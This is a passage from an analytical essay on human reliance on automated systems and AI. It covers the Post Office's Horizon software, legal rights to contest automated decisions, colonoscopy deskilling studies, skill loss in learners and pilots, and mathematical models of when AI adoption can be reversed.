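|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 120 | 24 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 12 | 120 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 120 | 1% |

With the same software, a shortfall is less likely to mean theft when the workforce is more honest. If theft occurs in 0.1% of branch-months, the software has to be right about 99.999% of the time before a shortfall alone makes theft 99% likely. Honest mistakes lower that likelihood further. If miscounted cash causes a shortfall in another 0.3% of branch-months, this adds 360 innocent shortfalls to the first row, and theft accounts for only one in five of that row's shortfalls.

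If the chance of a false shortfall is 0.1% each month, an honest sub-postmaster who runs a branch for 15 years has about a one in six chance of at least one. A second shortfall in the same year can be weaker evidence than it looks, because software faults often don't strike at random. If they did, fewer than one branch in 10,000 would have two false shortfalls in the same year, and a second one would look damning. But a fault that depends on a branch's equipment, its connection or the way its staff enter a certain transaction may recur there month after month, and then the second shortfall adds almost nothing to the case against the sub-postmaster.

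All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The number of convictions, however, was a real warning. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after 1996, when it says Horizon was first used. That is about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The rise does not prove that the software was at fault, because a better accounting system might have exposed thefts that the old methods missed. But it needed explaining, and only someone who could independently investigate a sample of shortfalls could have explained it. Each sub-postmaster saw only one branch, so had no way to notice the pattern.

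The presumption of correct operation does not address any of this. A computer that is right 99.9% of the time is working properly in the ordinary sense, but a court needs to compare how often it produces this kind of output when the accusation is false with how often the accusation is true. Few defendants could have obtained either number. When an organisation uses AI to flag fraud or cheating, the people it flags will need the same two numbers. Managers may be less inclined to look for these numbers as the system improves, for the reasons that Dell'Acqua's recruiters illustrated.

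### Seven years of trying to leave

The judgment of December 2019 gave the Post Office strong reason to replace Horizon. Nearly seven years later, its branches still use a later version of it. The Post Office first tried to build a successor, NBIT, in-house, but dropped the project in 2024 because of its rising cost and complexity. The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reported that in late 2025 the Post Office agreed an extension with Fujitsu from April 2026 to the end of March 2027, which a spokeswoman called a "bridging extension". The extra year cost £47 million. The London Economic cited BBC sources who thought the arrangement might run to 2028 and new software was still a "long way off".

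On 21 May 2026 the Post Office named two new suppliers. Accenture, a consulting company, won a £322.8 million contract to run Horizon, and OneView Commerce, an American retail software company, won a £169.2 million contract to supply new point-of-sale software. The two companies are to build Horizon's replacement together. LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reported that Fujitsu would keep supporting the work until its formal exit and that nothing would change in branches for the time being. The Post Office planned to sign with OneView on 3 June, then postponed the signing three times, to 8 July at the earliest. In late July, LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reported that Fujitsu's contract was still due to end at the end of March 2027.

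The plan replaces the supplier before the software. Accenture is to take over Horizon, which Fujitsu built and has run for more than 25 years, and branches will keep using it after Fujitsu leaves until the new system is ready. This is slower than replacing both at once but probably safer, since branches have to keep serving customers in the meantime.

Much of the difficulty of replacing Horizon comes from the decision to have software made specially for the Post Office. No other product did the same job, and the accounts and daily routines of thousands of branches came to depend on this one. Fujitsu has earned more than £2.5 billion from the contract, or roughly £100 million a year. A government spokesperson blamed the continued use of Horizon on "past under-investment", which is partly right, but the abandoned NBIT project suggests that money alone would not have been enough.

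OneView is to provide a standard product from its own cloud service, which Computer Weekly describes as a change of strategy. A standard product should be easier to compare with its rivals and easier to leave. But the deal runs for at least ten years, and with such software the supplier normally keeps the records and decides when to update it. Unless the contract gives the Post Office, and through it the sub-postmasters, direct access to complete transaction records, sub-postmasters could again face a dispute over a shortfall without being able to contest the system's figures.

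### Legal rights to contest an automated output

In January 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it. At the launch, the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence, Computer Weekly reported. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. As of September 2026, the ministry had not published its promised summary of the responses or announced a reform, so the presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters remains the law.

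There is a reasonable case for keeping some version of the presumption. Computer evidence now appears in a great many trials, and courts handle so many driving offences that requiring full proof of every device could bring them to a halt. If Parliament simply restored section 69, it might now cover every text message. The ministry therefore proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software *generates*, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection software, and exclude what a device merely *records*, such as photographs and emails.

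The distinction is sensible, but the ministry does not apply it consistently. The ministry would also leave out breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor's signal. The better reason for treating breathalysers differently is that someone can check them against a known sample. By that reasoning, the test for other software should be whether anyone independent has checked it, and how recently. Horizon would have failed that test for most of its history.

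Shifting the burden of proof would help only if defendants could also get the records. AI may make this harder, because prosecutors have begun to look to it to sort the material they must disclose. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a fraud investigation with five million documents. A system that searches for signs of fraud may find the incriminating words and miss a dull email that would have helped the defence. Investigators can explain why they set a document aside, but part of the explanation for an AI system's choice may lie in a proprietary model they did not build and cannot inspect. A defendant could then have to challenge the AI system's selection of documents to get the evidence needed to challenge the output of another computer system.

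Outside the criminal courts, the main European right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. Britain inherited this rule, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, while keeping the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

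Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Post Office staff made the decisions to demand repayment and to prosecute, so the article would probably not have protected most sub-postmasters even if it had existed at the time. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A sub-postmaster might argue by analogy that Horizon's shortfall figure was itself an automated decision because staff nearly always accepted it, though no court has had to rule on that.

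Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of, although the experiments with doctors and radiologists suggest that awareness is a weak protection. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment and credit scoring. It helps a person find out that an output is wrong, but it does not oblige anyone to change it. Neither article would cover Horizon, because software that only follows rules written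 by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

The high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The effect on Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, whose starting date was also 2 August 2026, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

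Until then, people in the EU who want an explanation must rely mainly on the GDPR. In February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that they can require an intelligible account of the procedure that actually produced their result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

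## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection rates after routine use of AI

Sub-postmasters still had the skill to dispute Horizon's figures, since they could count their own cash, but they lacked access to the records. With AI in medicine, the worry is that doctors have everything they need to see on a screen but may no longer notice it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, are harmless at first but can turn into cancer over the years, so the endoscopist removes them. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. It can only detect growths that the endoscopist brings into view, because it doesn't steer the camera.

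An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. The measure is crude, because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, but it does predict patients' later outcomes. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley and colleagues (2014) studied about 315,000 colonoscopies in California and found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would develop bowel cancer in the following years.

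### Four centres, before and after

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is based on records from four Polish centres that had joined a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Each centre introduced ENDO-AID, a detection system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Patients who came for diagnosis, outside the screening trial, got whichever setting applied that day.

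The researchers studied diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in two periods of about three months, one starting on 8 September 2021, before the AI system arrived, and one ending on 9 March 2022, after it arrived. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system arrived, so that the doctors had time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

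| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In procedures without AI, the share of patients with an adenoma found fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

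If the Californian association applied directly, a six-point fall would mean about a 20% higher risk of later cancer. That estimate is probably too high, because the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The missing adenomas were therefore probably mostly less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas are rare, and the sample was too small to rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

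### What AI adds while it is on

Randomised trials mostly show that AI software raises detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials that put the average gain at 8.1 percentage points. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials and nearly 39,000 patients, reports a relative gain of 26% for ENDO-AID, the system used in Poland. At the Polish centres' starting rate, that would be about seven percentage points.

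Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) acknowledge in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that results in ordinary practice have been weaker, but their own study is an exception. They randomly chose which US veterans' facilities would get computer-aided detection devices and followed more than 334,000 colonoscopies. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose four points at the facilities with AI and fell slightly at those without.

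The extra adenomas found with AI tend to be small. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) describes a meta-analysis in which AI found more adenomas but no more advanced growths. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants that found a significant gain in only one subgroup. The gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up. AI also leads doctors to remove roughly 11% to 39% more growths that were never going to become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

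Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI can raise the rate by marking tiny adenomas already in view, without the doctor inspecting more thoroughly. A percentage point gained through AI may therefore benefit patients less than a point lost through carelessness harms them, which makes the gain hard to weigh against the loss.

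Even if the points are worth the same, the usual way of measuring the gain can mislead. Suppose that doctors had a detection rate of *B* before AI arrived, that working with AI lowers their unaided rate by *L*, and that switching the AI on raises the rate by *m* over what the same doctors now achieve without it. If they use AI in a share *u* of procedures, the overall rate becomes

*B* − *L* + *u* × *m*.

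The deployment raises detection only if *u* is greater than *L* ÷ *m*. With a loss of 6 percentage points and a measured gain of 8.1, doctors would have to use AI in 74% of procedures to return to the original detection rate. In Poland the measured gain was only 3 points, so on these figures even using AI in every procedure would not have offset the loss. The overall detection rate after AI was introduced, counting procedures with and without it, was 24.0%.

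Budzyń and colleagues raise the same problem about the trials. If the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, part of the apparent gain may come from a decline in their performance without it. The veterans' study is less vulnerable to this because it compared whole facilities. Its result is good evidence that deploying AI can be beneficial overall, but it can't show how well those doctors would now perform without the devices.

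### What else changed that winter

The Polish researchers compared one season with the next instead of assigning doctors to work with or without AI for three months. Much besides AI changed between the two seasons.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnosis, and the number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients still waiting may well have been less likely to have adenomas than those doctors had already admitted. The patients were also slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), and the adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from those 60 and over. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

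The researchers answer that the second group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. Their point about men is fair, but the one about sedation is weaker because sedated patients in their data had no higher detection rate than others.

A change in patients would also explain why the detection rate with AI (25.3%) was lower than the earlier rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, then 22.4% was a normal result for unaided doctors and AI added about three percentage points, close to what the veterans' study found. Loss of skill can also account for the figures, if AI compensated for only half of the loss.

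The fall was also uneven. At one centre, the detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not AI is introduced, and the researchers accept that this could explain the large falls at the better-performing centres.

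It seems more likely that the doctors were paying less attention than that they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since they had built up their skill over 27 years and had only three months with AI. The 734 procedures with AI come to about 39 for each doctor, not counting screening patients or the excluded first weeks. Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards attention as the explanation, suggesting that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. But they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the most direct sign of reduced effort.

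*Deskilling* would be the wrong word for a lapse in attention. A hospital can correct a lapse within days by telling staff that they are working without AI and measuring their performance, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

The journal printed three letters in reply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may instead spend effort on exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the software is missing or wrong. This view is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the Polish doctors put the effort to better use, and the number of advanced adenomas they found did not rise. Levartovsky and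 Kopylov, in another letter, worry more about trainees, who may come to rely on the boxes the software draws and never learn to search for growths themselves.

In their reply, the Polish researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and said that proper trials must first determine whether the effect is real. That is more modest than the headlines were, and it seems right. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the result as an early signal and says that changes in patients, season or general trends could still explain it. Detection rates fell slightly at the American facilities without AI too, so they can drift for other reasons.

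### Norway and Japan

No Polish centre ever withdrew the AI system, although some later accounts say that this happened. The closest thing to a test of withdrawal is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, published in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers counted procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

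| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they did not keep the benefit afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's results after AI were significantly better or worse than those before it.

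This is reassuring, but less so about experienced doctors than it first appears. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it was a weak test of dependence. The confidence interval is also consistent with a fall of about five points. The measure ignores growths under 5 mm, so it could miss much of a decline like the one in Poland if the adenomas that went undetected there were mostly tiny.

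Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so its effect on their habits may have been at its strongest, and it may wear off once the system is gone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is in a good position to test this.

A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as they had in Poland. The study included 53 doctors and ran for three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Among 4,712 matched procedures, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved even with the AI off, and the others stayed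 about the same.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide an initial drop. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a generally admiring editorial, also notes that the research team included developers of the software. Henry and East noticed in the detailed results that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16), and wondered whether the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths.

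Okumura, in *Reply to Henry and East*, thinks this unlikely because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. He attributes the difference to chance or to unmeasured differences between the patients. He is probably right, but if the matching left one group with twice as many cancers, it may also have left differences between the groups large enough to hide a modest loss of skill.

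Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look less likely than it did in August 2025, but they don't exclude a temporary loss. None of them randomised doctors to a long period with or without AI and then tested them without it, which is the trial that would settle the question.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

All 19 Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the software existed. A trainee who has always had the software has no such skill to lose and may never develop much of it. Experiments that take AI away from learners have produced clearer results than experiments on experts.

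Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, pupils reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised problems and then sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some had a version that teachers had set up to give hints but not answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

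Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have thought both had succeeded. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar study with adults at the AI company Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete short tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a developer needs to contest what an AI has written. The AI group finished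 the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well in the quiz, while those who had it write everything tended to do badly. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations might have scored better anyway.

The pupils and developers were learning something new and were tested the same day, so neither experiment shows deskilling. But both show that good performance with AI can conceal a failure to learn, at least for a while. An editorial on the veterans' study, quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, raises this possibility for endoscopy trainees, whose weaknesses might stay hidden until they have to work without the software.

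The evidence from endoscopy itself is less worrying, but limited. The less experienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI than before, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to those trained without it, and concluded that training with AI improved their later work. The study included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could have accounted for the result.

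The difference between losing a skill and never learning it affects who can work without the AI when a hospital needs them to. An experienced doctor whose skill has declined can probably recover it with some practice, but someone who never learned it needs full training, which a hospital can't provide during an outage. Bainbridge's warning about the next generation of operators therefore applies to hospitals even if no individual's skill declines.

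### How pilots keep their hand in

Airlines have had this problem for decades. Autopilots fly most of an airline flight, and pilots fly by hand for take-off, usually for landing, and when something goes wrong. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert urging airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable. That July an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. American investigators found that the airline's policy discouraged manual flying, and that more manual flying in training would probably have helped the pilot notice how slow the aircraft had become.

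Two simulator studies suggest which skills fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their control of the aircraft mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed.

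This agrees with a broader review of skill decay by Arthur and colleagues (1998). Across 53 publications, people who had gone more than a year without practice performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, and mental skills declined more than physical ones. Many of the people in those studies were recent learners, so the figure probably overstates the loss for someone with 27 years' experience.

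How much practice is enough to maintain a skill is largely unknown. American and European rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. That is a workable minimum, but a pilot can meet it with a few minutes of hand flying, and it does little to maintain the mental skills that seem to fade first. No comparable number exists for colonoscopy.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI off, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov. Van de Sande and colleagues would also have hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which would be inexpensive and would give hospitals information they now have to guess. The Polish result casts some doubt on the sessions. Those doctors already worked without AI in 47% of their diagnostic procedures, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate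 still fell. If the fall was real, time with the AI off is not enough by itself to protect a skill.

The endoscopists lacked the feedback that pilots get from an instructor in a simulator. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma with the AI off usually never finds out. A hospital could record procedures done without the AI, run the software on the video afterwards, and show the doctor what it marked. This would not reveal growths that the camera never passed, and some of the marks would be false alarms. But doctors could learn from their ordinary work, and the hospital would have a regular measure of how its staff manage without the system.

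## Models of when AI adoption can be reversed

In the colonoscopy studies, researchers and hospitals decided when the AI was on. In many other workplaces, people choose whether to use AI, and they notice how well it works for their colleagues. Whether a group that relies on AI could go back to working without it therefore depends on those choices as well as on skill. No study seems to have followed a workforce through years of reliance and then a return to work without AI, so most of the thinking about this comes from mathematical models, including several from 2026.

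### Skill, practice and copying

The clearest of them is by Renaud Lambiotte, a mathematician at Oxford. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines a large group of people who all do the same task, either with their own skill or with AI. A person's skill *s* is the quality of their unaided work, from 0 to 1. Someone working without AI earns *s*, and someone working with AI earns

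*b* − *cx*.

Here *b* is the benefit of AI, which rises when AI's price falls, and *x* is the share of people using it. The term *cx* reflects the value AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar work. Lambiotte leaves this effect out (*c* = 0) for most of his results, including those below.

Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

- without AI, d*s*/d*t* = *λ*(1 − *s*)
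- with AI, d*s*/d*t* = −*λs*

The rate *λ* sets how fast people gain skill through practice and lose it by relying on AI. If *λ* is 0.2 a week, someone with no skill reaches a skill level of 0.63 after five weeks of practice, and an expert who relies on AI for five weeks falls to 0.37.

From time to time each person reconsiders how they work. With a small probability *μ*, they pick one of the two ways at random. Otherwise they look at a random colleague and, if the colleague works differently, copy them with probability

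½ + ½*β* × (colleague's earnings − own earnings),

where *β* measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. With *β* = 0.8, an AI user who earns 0.6 and meets an expert who earns 1 switches 66% of the time. But the AI user does not acquire the expert's skill by switching. They earn whatever their own skill is worth, which may be very little.

Averaging over the whole group, and measuring time in the average interval between one person's decisions, gives an equation for adoption:

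d*x*/d*t* = *μ*(½ − *x*) + *β*(1 − *μ*)*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *cx* − *m*).

Here, *m* is the average skill of the people who currently work without AI. Random choices move adoption towards one half, and copying raises it whenever using AI pays more than those people earn on average.

### Two stable outcomes

Suppose for now that random choices are very rare. In a group of experts everyone earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. But once everybody relies on AI, they do not stop using it if *b* falls to just below 1. A person who gives up AI then starts with almost no skill, earns little for a while and may well return to AI before relearning the job. Lambiotte shows that the group gives up AI only if the skill of people who give it up, averaged over the time they go without it, is greater than *b*. With *λ* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.8, that happens only when *b* is below 0.32.

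For any benefit between 0.32 and 1, a group of experts stays expert and a group of AI users stays reliant. This is *bistability*, meaning that the same conditions allow two stable outcomes and the group's history determines which one occurs. It leads to *hysteresis*, in which a temporary change has a lasting effect. If skills never faded, both thresholds would be 1 and the group's reliance on AI would rise and fall with the benefit.

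The threshold for going back depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget, because a fully reliant group has already lost the skill. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while doubling the speed of forgetting does not change it. Refresher training therefore makes a return easier, whereas choosing AI tools that keep users thinking gives an organisation more time before the group becomes locked in.

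### A period of low prices

Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people to test the effect of a temporary advantage. He set *μ* to 0.02, which narrows the range of benefits with two stable outcomes to between 0.48 and 0.82. The example assumes that people reconsider about once a week.

At first *b* is 0.6 and nearly everyone is an expert. The adoption equation gives about 3% using AI, roughly half of whom chose it at random. A supplier then cuts its price, which raises *b* to 1.2, so using AI now has a higher payoff than expert work. Adoption grows slowly at first because there are few users to copy, then faster as the skills of those who switched begin to fade. Some weeks later the price goes back up and *b* returns to 0.6.

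If the low price lasted 15 weeks, the group went back to working without AI in all 20 simulations. At 16 weeks it stayed reliant on AI in 30% of them, and at 17 weeks or more it stayed reliant in all of them. When the group stayed reliant, about 95% of people still used AI, and average skill was about 0.05. People using AI earned 0.6, while experts had earned 1 before the discount, so nearly everyone was worse off than if the supplier had never cut its price.

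The equations also show why so few escape. A person with no skill needs about four and a half weeks of practice to earn 0.6 without AI. If random choices are ignored, only about 6% of those who give up AI last that long, because they keep meeting colleagues who earn more.

Everyone in this model can still relearn the skill. They stay reliant on AI because each person decides alone and considers only current earnings. If a manager made everyone work without AI for five weeks, average skill would rise from 0.05 to about 0.65, and the group would then do better by continuing without it. Output during those weeks would average about 0.40 instead of 0.60. An organisation that could tolerate losing a third of its output for five weeks could rebuild its skills this way, but competing firms or freelancers might not, since whoever practised first would lose business to the rest.

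The numbers of weeks are only illustrative, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and endoscopists with 27 years' experience would surely not lose most of their skill in five weeks. The more useful result is that the discount had to last longer to lock the group in when skill faded more slowly. It took about 37 weeks when skill faded at a quarter of the original speed, and 11 weeks when it faded at four times that speed.

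### Who holds the skill

A group's average skill may not show whether the group can go back to working without AI. Suppose 700 people in a group of 1,000 use AI. If 600 of the 1,000 are experts and the other 400 have no skill, average skill is 0.6 regardless of how many of the experts use AI. But whether the group can go back depends on how many do, according to the boundary Lambiotte fitted to his simulations at a benefit of 0.6.

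| Experts among the 300 non-users | Experts among the 700 AI users | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | Everyone goes back to working without AI |
| 60 | 540 | Everyone ends up using AI |

People copy the results they see. An expert who works without AI shows colleagues that working without it gets good results, but when an expert uses AI, colleagues can't see the expert's skill in the results, and that skill is fading. In these simulations, a unit of skill held by a non-user had about three times the influence of one held by an AI user. The best rule based on average skill alone predicted the outcome in 86% of runs. Equations that tracked average skill in both groups and how widely skill varied did so in 97%.

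Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) presented a similar model a month earlier in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, which includes the loss of value from similar work. When they gave everyone the average skill, the model had two stable outcomes for benefits from about 0.33 to 0.92. When they tracked each person's skill and let it adapt about as fast as people changed their way of working, that range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who keep practising stay good at the job, so they remain worth copying even when most of the group has lost its skill.

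The drawback is a divided workforce. Frigerio and colleagues find that when people rarely change how they work, skill levels cluster at the two extremes. For an organisation facing an outage, this may be better than everyone being mediocre, since a hospital with ten excellent endoscopists and ten who cannot work unaided can still see half its patients. But the hospital then depends on the ten excellent ones staying.

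Both models assume that AI gives every user the same result, whatever their skill. Lambiotte tested a version in which skilled users get more out of the AI. In a variant where similar work loses some value, the range of benefits with two stable outcomes narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05 when an expert using AI earned 0.4 more than an unskilled user. The assumption of equal results fits a very accurate system better than a mediocre one, because a nearly perfect system leaves little for the user's skill to add. If the mechanism is real, it should therefore be strongest for the most accurate systems.

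### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han reached a more drastic conclusion in *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026). Their model tracks human capability *H* and delegation *D*, the share of work that people hand to AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

In the capability equation, *α* is the speed of learning and *β* is the speed of forgetting (a different *β* from Lambiotte's). People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number *ε* makes it possible for people who know nothing to start learning. In the delegation equation, *K* is the capability of the AI, *γ* is how strongly people respond when the AI is better than they are, and *δ* is the social pressure to delegate because others do.

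As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with full delegation. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In the model, better AI makes human capability less stable.

Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at a *K* of about 0.85, based on a simulation of 100 people with random noise over 200 steps. Average capability stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, then drops to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Without noise, the equations tip only at *K* = 1, but the noise tips people at lower values. Varying the rates moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, and a different start would probably move the threshold too, because the model has two stable outcomes. The 0.85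 figure is not a safety limit for real AI systems, although Park and colleagues compare it with benchmark scores and put most leading models since GPT-4 above it.

Their trap is also harder to escape than Lambiotte's, in which people stop using AI if its benefit falls far enough. In their model, full delegation is stable for every value of *K*, so social pressure alone would keep people with no skill delegating to an AI that had become useless. That is hard to believe of an organisation whose work had visibly stopped.

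The equations also do not support the warning that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The paper's supplement puts the time to go from no capability to half at about 2,000 units, but with its baseline values (*α* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01) and no delegation, the capability equation gives about 92. Losing half of full capability takes about 23 units at the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, so relearning takes roughly four times as long as forgetting. This is a serious problem, but a much smaller one than the warning describes.

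The estimates of the forgetting rate are weak as well. Park and colleagues took one observed decline from each of several fields and calculated

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time.

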